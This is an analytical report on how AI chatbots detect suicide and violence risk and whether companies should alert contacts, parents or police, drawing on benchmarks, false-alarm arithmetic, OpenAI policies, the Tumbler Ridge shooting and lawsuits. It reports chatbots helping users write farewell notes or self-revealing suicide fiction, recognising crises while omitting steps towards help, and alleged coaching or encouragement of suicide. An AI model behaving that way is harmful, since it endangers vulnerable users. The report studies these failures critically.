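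Transluce deliberately made many of its simulated users difficult, so these percentages do not show how often real conversations go wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations to make the simulated users more lifelike. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, where they may have behaved differently than in the consumer apps.

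*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition more directly. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do, and a panel of three AI judges checked the replies of 25 models against those lists. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognising the crisis. The best met 93.3% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. Llama 4 Maverick was also one of the three judges, yet the panel agreed closely with clinicians. A model can evidently check a reply against a written criterion and still fail to notice a crisis when nobody has told it what to look for.

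Models also recognised crises without acting on them fully. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognition, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Most of these lapses were partial, and in a sample of 200 such conversations, only 5.5% contained no route to human help. When Rein and colleagues showed the models a reply that included what their own had left out, the models preferred it only about a tenth of the time. This would matter if a company let the chatbot decide when to alert someone, because it might recognise the danger but favour a weaker response than a clinician would.

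The scores also hardly changed with urgency, averaging between 70% and 72% whether the user was contemplating harm, planning it or acting on it. One company's service returned an empty reply in 7.5% of the conversations, probably because of a filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user grew more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. An alert based on that filter would mostly flag people who sounded upset.

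Some other results are harder to interpret because a model can notice a risk without mentioning it. Sentio University's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* gives further figures from the test in which therapists role-played clients with the open model OLMo-2-32b. In the first exchange, the model named the risk after about 85% of disclosures of past self-injury but only about 27% of disclosures of past suicidal ideation. One would expect the reverse, since people often injure themselves without wanting to die, while someone who describes past suicidal thoughts has raised suicide directly.

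The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to reach out to someone, so it may have detected more than it named. Clinicians disagree about whether a reply has to name the distress, which is why recognition was the quality they agreed on least in DistressBench. The role-play tested one model, released in April 2025, and five of the 5,040 possible orders in which a client could reveal seven risk factors. It shows that recognition can depend heavily on the kind of risk a person discloses, but it doesn't establish that today's chatbots have the same blind spot.

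### Indirect signs and long conversations

Recent models still do badly when the danger is implied. Many of the remaining failures Transluce found came when a user presented distress as a task. The models would help write fiction about suicide even when the details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study*. A recent model may give a helpline number and write the farewell note in the same reply. An alert system could easily catch the word "suicide" in such a request, but would then have to distinguish these users from people writing novels.

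The company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each lasting 10 to 15 turns. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the six models Mpathic tested did fairly well with explicit risk but struggled with subtler signs, and their advice tended to get worse as conversations went on. AI laboratories pay Mpathic to improve how their models handle such conversations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem is unsolved.

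It is hard to show that length itself causes the decline. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations with several turns, but the longer conversations may have been harder for other reasons, and nearly all of them had only three user messages. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to judge each reply in turn, hoping to find where a conversation went wrong. The clinicians agreed barely more often than chance, and the researchers dropped the analysis. If experts cannot agree on when a conversation becomes dangerous, it will be hard to train software to raise an alert at that moment.

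Context can also help a model recognise risk. Stamatis and colleagues studied Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours, in which some symbols stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and the colours showed how close the user was to acting. When the user later sent only the symbols, the separate software that scans Ash's messages for risk missed them, but the chatbot recognised their meaning and gave the user crisis resources.

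### False alarms in tests and in real use

Most of these tests reveal little about false alarms, because almost every simulated user is in trouble. A model that treated everybody as suicidal would do well on recognition in DistressBench. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) did include a control group. A language model played 100 invented users, of whom 30 were at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. Another model then judged the conversations using up to 35 questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked directly about suicide and guided the user to human help. *VERA-MH* tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and gave each a grid of ratings instead of a single score.

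Ten users without risk are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms. With the recommended two conversations each, a system that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred would have about a four in five chance of making no mistakes in all 20. The scoring rules also class a false alarm as having low potential for harm, which is sensible if the chatbot only asks an unnecessary question but would not be if it called the police.

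A further problem is that simulated users meant to be in great danger may not come across that way. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH. The clinicians agreed well about how safely the chatbots had behaved (0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the AI judge agreed well with their consensus (0.81). But the clinicians gave mixed ratings of how well the conversations reflected the level of risk assigned to each user.

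Spring Health, which created VERA-MH, reports that its own AI scored 76 on the test, and 82 after staff used the results to improve the AI. The gain may be real, but the test reuses the same 100 invented users, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a system to those users.

Real conversations give a better idea of false alarms. Stamatis and colleagues ran an AI judge four times over each of 20,000 sessions with Ash, all from users who had agreed to research. In the first 10,000 sessions, the judge flagged 576 at least once as possibly containing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own scanning software had caught 300 of these. Clinical psychologists read the other 276 and found no risk content in 231 (84%).

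For the second 10,000 sessions, the researchers sent the psychologists only those that the judge had flagged in at least three of the four runs. The judge flagged 224 sessions, and of the 68 that the scanning software had missed, 33 were false alarms. The stricter threshold reduced false alarms considerably, but it probably also led the researchers to miss some people whose words were ambiguous.

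The psychologists did not review the sessions that both systems had flagged. Even if all of those were genuine, at most 60% of the judge's first batch of flags and at most 85% of its second were correct. Of the 80 genuine sessions that the scanning software had missed, Ash gave crisis resources in 77, and the other three concerned self-harm, not suicide. The study did not measure how often the scanning software raised false alarms, which a company would most need to know before connecting it to a phone.

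### Why rare dangers produce false alarms

Even a very accurate alert will often be wrong if few of the people it scans are in danger. The share who are in danger is the *base rate*, and the share of alerts that are correct is the *precision*. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of people in danger whom the alert catches and *f* the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

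OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users express suicidal plans or intent in a given week, which is 1,500 people in every million. If an alert catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, it will correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag 9,985. Only about one in eight of its alerts (12.5%) will be correct. The 95%, the 1% and every other error rate in the table below are assumptions for illustration, because no company has published measured rates for a general chatbot.

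| Assumed situation, per million users | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% in danger, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12.5% |
| 0.15% in danger, 0.1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| 3% in danger, 1% of the rest wrongly flagged | 28,500 | 9,700 | 75% |
| 0.15% in danger, 1% wrongly flagged, then staff review | 1,283 | 499 | 72% |

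Making the alert ten times less likely to flag a harmless user raises precision to 59%. For nine in ten alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in 6,300. The third row shows why a mental health app has an easier task than a general chatbot. Roughly 3% of the first batch of Ash sessions may have contained risk content, but that figure counts sessions and includes self-harm, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

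At ChatGPT's scale of 1.2 billion weekly users, the error rates in the first row would produce 1.7 million correct alerts and 12 million false ones every week. A tenth of the false-alarm rate would still produce 1.2 million false alerts. In both cases the software would miss 90,000 people a week who had expressed a plan or intent. The true numbers could be better or worse, because both the error rates and the 0.15% are uncertain. A correct alert means only that the person expressed a plan or intent, not that they would have acted on it.

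### What a human reviewer can mend

Companies that alert outsiders, including OpenAI, have staff check what the software flags. Reviewers can remove many of the mistakes in recognition, because a person who reads the whole conversation can usually spot a song lyric, a homework essay or a joke. The psychologists who read the Ash sessions agreed on 97% of them. Suppose reviewers dismiss 95% of the false alerts and mistakenly dismiss 10% of the correct ones. Precision then rises from 12.5% to 72%, as in the last row of the table, but the share of people in danger whom the whole system catches falls from 95% to 85.5%.

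If each review took five minutes, the weaker software's 13.7 million alerts a week would require about 28,500 full-time staff, and the better software's alerts would require about 6,000. A company with fewer reviewers would have to raise the alert threshold and miss more people, or spend less time on each case. With the weaker software, reviewers would also read seven private conversations by people who are not expressing a plan for every one by someone who is. Those seven people would lose some privacy even if nobody contacted them.

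Reviewers cannot find people the software never flagged, and they cannot tell from a transcript whether a user told the truth. They are in a worse position to predict what will happen than the clinicians whose predictions were so poor, because they cannot ask another question or watch the person's face. A crisis counsellor can stay on the line and often sees the danger ease before anyone has to act. When a reviewer reads a transcript an hour later, the crisis may have already passed or become worse.

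### Schools and Facebook

Companies were sending automated alerts about suicide years before chatbots became popular. Many American schools pay for software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that one such product, Gaggle, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months, and that school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle's staff screen alerts before passing them on, so many mistakes can remain even after screening. Gaggle also looks for threats, bullying and nudity, so these figures don't give a false-alarm rate for suicide alone.

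According to the same report, a school district in Polk County, Florida, received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Nobody has published what became of the hospitalised pupils or how many would otherwise have harmed themselves, so the figure could reflect timely rescues, needless trauma or some of each.

In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for suicidal posts across much of the world. Staff reviewed what it found and contacted the emergency services in the most urgent cases. In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people over the previous year. Facebook did not publish how many of them had been in danger or how they fared. The New York Times described a case in Ohio in which a woman told the officer at her door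 that she was not suicidal, but he had her go to hospital for an evaluation.

Facebook's software could also use comments from friends. The company said that comments such as "Are you ok?" were among the strongest signs that a post was serious. People who know someone can often tell a dark joke from a warning. Friends can't comment on a private conversation with a chatbot, and if someone confides only in the chatbot, there may be nobody who can help a reviewer judge whether the danger is real.

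There is some evidence that monitoring changes what students write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, nearly six in ten students agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas because what they did online might be monitored. Eight in ten said they were more careful about what they searched for. The survey relied on students' own accounts of their habits and did not ask specifically about suicidal thoughts. But if distressed students also hold back, the software will miss more of those in danger, while the homework essays will still set it off.

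## Whom do AI companies alert now, and what does the law require?

OpenAI may alert three kinds of people about what someone types into ChatGPT: a friend or relative chosen by an adult user, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, and the police. Whom it alerts depends on the user's age and settings, and on whether the user or someone else is in danger.

### From a message to an alert

An adult who wants a friend to hear about a crisis has to arrange it beforehand. Under the Trusted Contact feature, which OpenAI began to introduce on May 7, 2026, the user nominates one other adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes what happens if the company's software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests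 a serious safety concern:

1. ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
2. A small team of specially trained staff reviews the situation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
3. If the reviewers think there may be a serious safety concern, ChatGPT sends the contact an email, a text message or a notification in the app.
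4. The message gives only the general reason, that self-harm came up in a worrying way. It asks the contact to check in and links to advice on how to do so, but includes no details or transcript of the chat.

The user hears about the possible alert before any human has reviewed it, which gives them a chance to tell the friend themselves. Warning the user first is promising, since Fox and colleagues found that adolescents whose therapists had involved them in telling a parent mostly reported no harm. But users flagged by mistake also get the warning. Reviewers can spare the friend a needless message, but the user, having already learned that ChatGPT monitors for such remarks, may be more guarded next time.

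The vague message protects the user's privacy but conveys less urgency. A friend who reads it at midnight does not know whether the user has a plan, so cannot easily tell whether to drive over or call in the morning. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether a user can stop the message by removing the contact while staff are still reviewing the conversation. A violent partner could also insist on being the contact, and would then be told whenever the user seemed desperate.

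The arrangement also depends on people enrolling before they need it. Someone who turned to AI to avoid worrying a friend, as most people in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey had, may never nominate one. In August 2025 OpenAI was also considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, which might have allowed a warm handoff, but the May 2026 announcement did not include the network.

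Teenagers have less say in who is alerted. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their accounts to a teenager's. They cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if its software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Parents get only the information they need to support the teenager's safety. "Possible signs of acute distress" sounds like a lower threshold than "a serious safety concern", but both phrases are too vague to be sure.

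In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on August 26, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", to respect people's privacy. Three weeks later its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for minors. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and if it could not and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

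OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew the August statement for adults when it described its police referrals in April 2026 or launched Trusted Contact in May. Both times, it said it encourages suicidal users to seek emergency help themselves, and it mentioned notifying the police only about harm to others. The policy therefore probably still applies to adults, but OpenAI left itself free to change it by using the word "currently".

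| Who is in danger | When OpenAI alerts someone | Who hears | Did the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult user with a Trusted Contact | Reviewers think there may be a serious safety concern | The contact | Yes, in advance |
| An adult user without one | Apparently never | No one outside OpenAI | Nothing to agree to |
| A teenager with a linked account | Software and reviewers detect possible acute distress | The parent | Not to the particular alert |
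| Somebody other than the user | Reviewers judge the risk imminent and credible | The police | No |

### What other companies do

The other large companies have mostly referred users to outside help. In December 2025 Anthropic described a small AI model that scans conversations on its Claude chatbot for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it detects them, a banner offers the user helplines and other sources of human support. Anthropic requires Claude users to be adults, so it has no parents to notify.

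Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, introduced a pop-up in 2024 that directs people who mention self-harm or suicide to a crisis line. In 2025 it began offering parents a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had discussed. That November it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, so it no longer had to decide when to alert parents about them.

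Meta has come closest to OpenAI's approach. In February 2026 it announced that Instagram would alert parents who use its supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm. It also said it was building similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI.

In March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his son's suicide, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged it. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports a further allegation, that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks but the company never restricted it. Google has said that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Both statements could be true if the flags led only to more referrals, or to records that no human read.

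### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. Staff debated whether to alert the police, but OpenAI decided against it and banned the account. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school. She then died by suicide.

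O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on February 26. In June 2025, OpenAI had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral. The company made the criteria more flexible several months before the letter, because someone may be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, a means or a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police under the new criteria if the company discovered it today. OpenAI found a second account belonging to Van Rootselaar only after the police named her.

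If OpenAI adopted the new criteria several months before late February, it probably had them before the attack, and the account it had banned in June already met them. It apparently had not rechecked its old cases. A reporter asked OpenAI when the criteria had changed, but Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* includes no answer from the company. In March, Altman assured the Canadian government that OpenAI would review past cases under the new criteria.

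It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the killings. British Columbia's government has asserted that "one telephone call to the RCMP", the national police, could have done so (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Robert Diab, a law professor in the province, notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the police already knew a lot. He writes that officers had made several mental health calls to the home and that Van Rootselaar had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. The police had also seized guns from the household, then returned them after their lawful owner petitioned.

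This history suggests that a warning might have achieved little, but it is also a reason to send one. The police knew about the hospital stays and the guns, and OpenAI knew what Van Rootselaar had been typing about gun violence, but neither had both pieces of information. An officer who has already taken guns from a user's address may learn a great deal from a vague remark that would mean almost nothing to a company.

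OpenAI has since defended the chatbot's behavior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company told a court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If those counts are right, hundreds of recommendations to seek help failed to prevent the attack. The counts also suggest that the danger was not subtle, though a crude filter can refuse prompts that pose no real threat.

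OpenAI added that after several of its newer, more cautious replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is a lawsuit defendant's account of one person's behaviour, but it fits the concern that stricter treatment at one company may send users to another that watches less closely.

### Why the police hear about threats but not suicide plans

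OpenAI already treated threats to others differently from suicide risk before the attack, and its rule on threats has since become stricter. In August 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. In April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Over the same period, its approach to suicidal adults moved towards alerts that they opt into.

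The main reason for treating violence and suicide differently is consent, since a pupil has no part in a conversation about attacking their school. OpenAI justified its restraint about suicide by the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT, but conversations about violence are just as private, so privacy alone cannot explain the difference.

The number of cases may also have mattered. OpenAI's estimated share and latest user count imply that about 1.8 million people a week tell ChatGPT about suicidal plans or intent. Referring one in a hundred of them to the police would mean 18,000 referrals a week. Threats of imminent violence are presumably much rarer, though OpenAI's published accounts of its process give no count. Police are also better able to stop an attack than to comfort someone in despair.

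Finally, a massacre brings political pressure that individual suicides rarely do. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa within two weeks of the shooting, and the company sent its letter two days after the meeting. In April Altman apologised publicly to the people of Tumbler Ridge for not alerting the police.

But the same person is often a danger both to themselves and to others. Van Rootselaar killed eight other people and herself. If a user describes wanting to die and to kill others, OpenAI's reviewers must decide which rule applies. A mistaken referral sends armed officers to a suicidal person who threatened no one. The new flexible criteria make this mistake more likely because they allow a referral even when the user has named no target, means or time.

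### What the statutes require

Two American state laws set rules for how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users, and neither requires the company to alert anyone else. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service such as 988. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

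California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

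From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many such referrals they issued. These reports should give outsiders a regular count, but they will not show how many referrals were false alarms, how many suicidal users the software missed or whether anyone rang the number.

So neither law requires escalation beyond a crisis-line referral, which most chatbots already offered. ChatGPT listed the 988 line among its suggestions to Sophie Rottenberg, and that reply would probably have satisfied both laws. The laws may still have made careless companies more careful. They also give companies reason to show the number often, since an unnecessary referral costs almost nothing and a missing one may cost $1,000 or more. Repeating the number may achieve little, since none of the people in Ajmani and colleagues' study reported calling a crisis line.

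Which products the laws cover is also debatable. Both define companion chatbots largely by whether they can sustain something like a human relationship with the user. A general assistant does not obviously fit that definition, but it fits better when a user has asked it to play a therapist called Harry and talks to it every night.

The CHAT Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would go further by requiring companies to inform a minor's parent immediately of any interaction with a companion chatbot involving suicidal ideation. Its threshold is far lower than OpenAI's because it covers passing thoughts as well as plans. The bill also leaves no obvious room for a reviewer to decide that telling a violent father would be dangerous. The requirement resembles the warning to adolescents in Lothen-Kline and colleagues' study, after which far fewer reported suicidal thoughts.

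The federal Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, a provider of electronic communications to give a user's messages to the government if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury to any person, including the user. It is uncertain whether the act covers chatbots. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. If it doesn't, the act neither restricts OpenAI's disclosures nor protects users' messages.

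### Canada's Bill C-34

Four months after Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which covers both chatbots and social media. The bill would bar people under 16 from holding social media accounts, at least temporarily, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce the new rules. The law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that chatbot services would have to meet crisis intervention requirements and could not let their chatbots pose as human.

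The commission would also issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, these would cover content that may signal that a person will cause death or serious harm "to another person". The bill would therefore make the same division as OpenAI's policy, in which the police are for threats to others and crisis support is for suicide.

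Guidelines from the commission would give companies a common standard that could be revised as evidence came in, but the bill's text would not settle how dangerous a message must look before a company reports it. Michael Geist's commentary *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) criticizes the bill for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations.

As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. The House of Commons heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of November 16, and the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had defended the bill before the committee. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) suggests that the text will change.

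### Could a court impose a duty?

Because statutes require no alert, the people suing AI companies have had to argue that ordinary principles of negligence and product safety already required one. Many of these suits allege a "failure to warn". In most of the suicide cases, this means that the company did not warn users that its product was dangerous, but in the Tumbler Ridge cases it also means that the company did not warn other people about a user.

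McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suit of the first kind, over the death of a user named Shamblin. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI should have warned users about psychological dependency, and that ChatGPT's humanlike design encouraged people to use it in place of human support. They also allege that OpenAI collected extensive data about Shamblin's suicidal thoughts while ChatGPT kept validating him. A company could lose such a case without a court deciding that it should have called someone.

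The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, has accused ChatGPT of coaching him to do it. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI has also cited referrals in its defence in the Tumbler Ridge cases. If courts accept the argument, companies will have a legal reason to refer users to help as often as possible and little reason to do more.

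The Tumbler Ridge suits test the second meaning. In April 2026, families of people killed and injured filed seven suits in a San Francisco federal court, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the account. People who had been present, including students, filed thirty more in September, and British Columbia filed its own on September 21. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. It wants an order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, and damages to help with the costs of recovery, which include mental health care and a replacement for the school.

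OpenAI first argued that the families' cases belonged in British Columbia. On December 7, 2026, it also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has. It has made a similar argument about a shooting at Florida State University, adding that it could not have known what the gunman planned. These are serious arguments, because the *Tarasoff* duty rests on a therapist's special relationship with a patient.

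Canadian law may offer another route to a duty to warn. kylaleelawyer's *British Columbia is suing OpenAI*, a newsletter by a lawyer in the province, explains that anyone who creates or controls a source of danger can owe a warning to people foreseeably at risk. On that theory, the plaintiffs would have to show that OpenAI helped create the danger or had some control over it, rather than that ChatGPT resembles a therapist. That would also be hard to prove if the chatbot refused most of what Van Rootselaar asked.

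A California stalking case is closer to *Tarasoff* because the possible victim is known. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend, who had just left a mental health facility, would go back to ChatGPT to plan violence against her. She alleges that she told the company she was his target and that it did nothing. OpenAI said it was first informed of the situation on April 8, the day before she sued, and suspended his account that day. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give the woman's lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This was an early order to prevent harm, and it did not establish that OpenAI had a duty to warn.

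In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and both estates are suing. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause one of the suits in favor of a parallel state case. The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims, so it also left open whether a duty exists.

US states have taken a different approach by suing OpenAI over its safety claims. Florida sued in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did so in October ("Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI", Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. To win on that claim, they need to show that OpenAI misled the public, but not that it owed a warning to any particular person. A victory might make companies more candid about what their chatbots do with users'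 disclosures without requiring them to escalate any.

The lawsuits can also expose what people confided. Judge Corley refused to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations entirely secret and allowed only narrow redactions, such as operational guidance on weapons and references to other people. Few users will be in that position, but someone who reads about the case may reasonably conclude that what they tell a chatbot could become public in court, whatever the company's policy on alerts.

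### Should companies have to report?

Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that companies should not decide for themselves when they can stay silent. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, said that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for missing one. He wants one minimum threshold for all companies in Canada. This would at least stop a dangerous user from finding a more lenient company, if the rule also covered foreign firms and users could not run a model on their own computers.

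Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues for a duty that courts would develop. By Lior's count, 29 American states require therapists to warn or protect, and another 17 permit them to. Lior thinks a similar but narrow duty could apply to AI companies when their software has flagged a conversation and staff have reviewed it, as happened with Van Rootselaar. A court would then decide whether the people who saw the warning signs acted reasonably, which is easier to judge than whether a language model has a defective design.

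Lior also argues that the duty would fit AI companies better than therapists in one respect, because companies owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. That is legally true, but the duty may still silence people who thought they had been promised confidentiality.

Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, perhaps through a warning to the authorities, a designated relative or an emergency contact, depending on the user's age and circumstances. Something like Trusted Contact, now optional, would then be expected. In the Gavalas case, a court could ask why 38 flags had led to no restriction and no call. But Lior accepts that the difficulties are considerable. Even trained therapists predict violence badly, a chatbot user may not name a victim, and there would be many false alarms.

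Diab opposes a legal duty to report threats. Doctors must report suspected child abuse and banks must report suspicious transactions, but Diab thinks AI companies are in a worse position to judge because they have only fragments of language. They do not know whether a user has a gun or a criminal record, or is writing a crime novel. Diab argues that if the law punished companies for missing a threat, they would report anything ambiguous and leave the police to sort it out. People who use chatbots to think through difficult emotions would then change what they say or stop using them.

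A simple calculation shows why a duty could have this effect. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user will kill someone, *L* what the company would lose in court if it had stayed silent, and *r* what it costs the company to send a report. A company that cares only about its own costs reports whenever

*p* × *L* > *r*, which is the same as *p* > *r* / *L*.

Suppose a report costs $500 and a lost lawsuit costs $50 million. The company will then report anyone whose chance of killing is above one in 100,000. At that threshold, 99,999 of every 100,000 people it reports would never have killed anyone. The company's calculation ignores the harm to them, unless it loses enough users to raise *r* or the law also makes careless reports expensive.

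How far this counts against Lior depends on the kind of duty. A statute that required companies to report every apparent threat would encourage over-reporting most. A duty of reasonable care would let a company defend a decision not to report and choose another response, such as closing the account. But companies cannot know in advance what a jury will think reasonable after a massacre, so even this duty would push them towards reporting.

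A duty that depends on what a company knows could also lead companies to stop scanning conversations, or stop having staff read them, so that they never learn of a threat. Lior raises this possibility but expects that courts would not accept deliberate ignorance, now that the dangers are well known. A statute could avoid the problem by requiring companies to look for threats as well as report them, but that would make surveillance of private conversations compulsory.

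Diab also considers a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body of trained threat assessors, who would decide what to pass on to the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to an agency that works this way. Diab thinks this would reduce over-reporting but not eliminate it, since the assessors would still start from fragments that software had picked out of millions of private conversations. They could do better if they were allowed to check names against police or hospital records, as the Tumbler Ridge case suggests they would need to. But then a false alarm would expose a person's medical history to strangers, and anyone who had been hospitalized after a suicide attempt would have a new reason not to confide in a chatbot.

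## Which ways of escalating would lose the fewest disclosures?

Diab and Lior disagree about whether the law should make companies act on dangerous conversations, but the outcome also depends on which action a company takes. It can offer the user a counsellor, message a friend the user chose, tell a parent or send the police. These steps differ in how much good they do and in how many people they scare out of disclosing. The first formula in this report combined the benefits and harms of escalation into a single number, so it cannot be used to compare the options.

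### A break-even model

Consider the people at risk who would tell a chatbot about it if nobody else could find out. For each of them, on average, let

- *s* be the good that the conversation itself does, compared with telling nobody
- *e* be the chance that telling leads to escalation
- *b* be the good that one such escalation does
- *f* be the number of false alerts, about users who are not at risk
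- *h* be the harm that one false alert does.

As before, *d* is the share of these people who stop telling because they expect escalation. Some of the other letters meant different things in earlier sections.

Without escalation, each person gains *s*. With it, only a share 1 − *d* still tell, each of them gains *s* + *eb*, and the false alerts cost *fh*. That cost does not shrink as people at risk fall silent, because novelists and pupils writing essays have no reason to stop. Escalation therefore does more good than harm only if

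(1 − *d*)(*s* + *eb*) − *fh* > *s*, which is the same as *d* < (*eb* − *fh*) / (*s* + *eb*).

The right-hand side is the largest share of disclosures that escalation can lose and still be worthwhile. Suppose *eb* is 0.5 and *fh* is 0.1, in arbitrary units. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a chatbot.

| Good done by the conversation (*s*) | Largest loss of disclosures that escalation can afford |
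|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 7% |

If talking to the chatbot does no good, escalation can deter almost four in five people from disclosing and still do more good than harm, because those people lose only the chance of being helped by escalation. If talking does ten times as much good as escalation adds, even a small loss of disclosures outweighs the benefit of escalating. The three studies of deterrence described earlier found losses of 14%, 36% and 88%. Only the smallest would be acceptable if *s* were 1, and none would be if *s* were 5.

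False alerts can make escalation a bad idea even if it deters nobody, since *eb* has to exceed *fh*. The weaker alert software in the earlier example raised seven false alerts for each correct one, so a correct alert would have to do more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm. After staff review there were about two false alerts for every five correct ones, which makes escalation much easier to justify.

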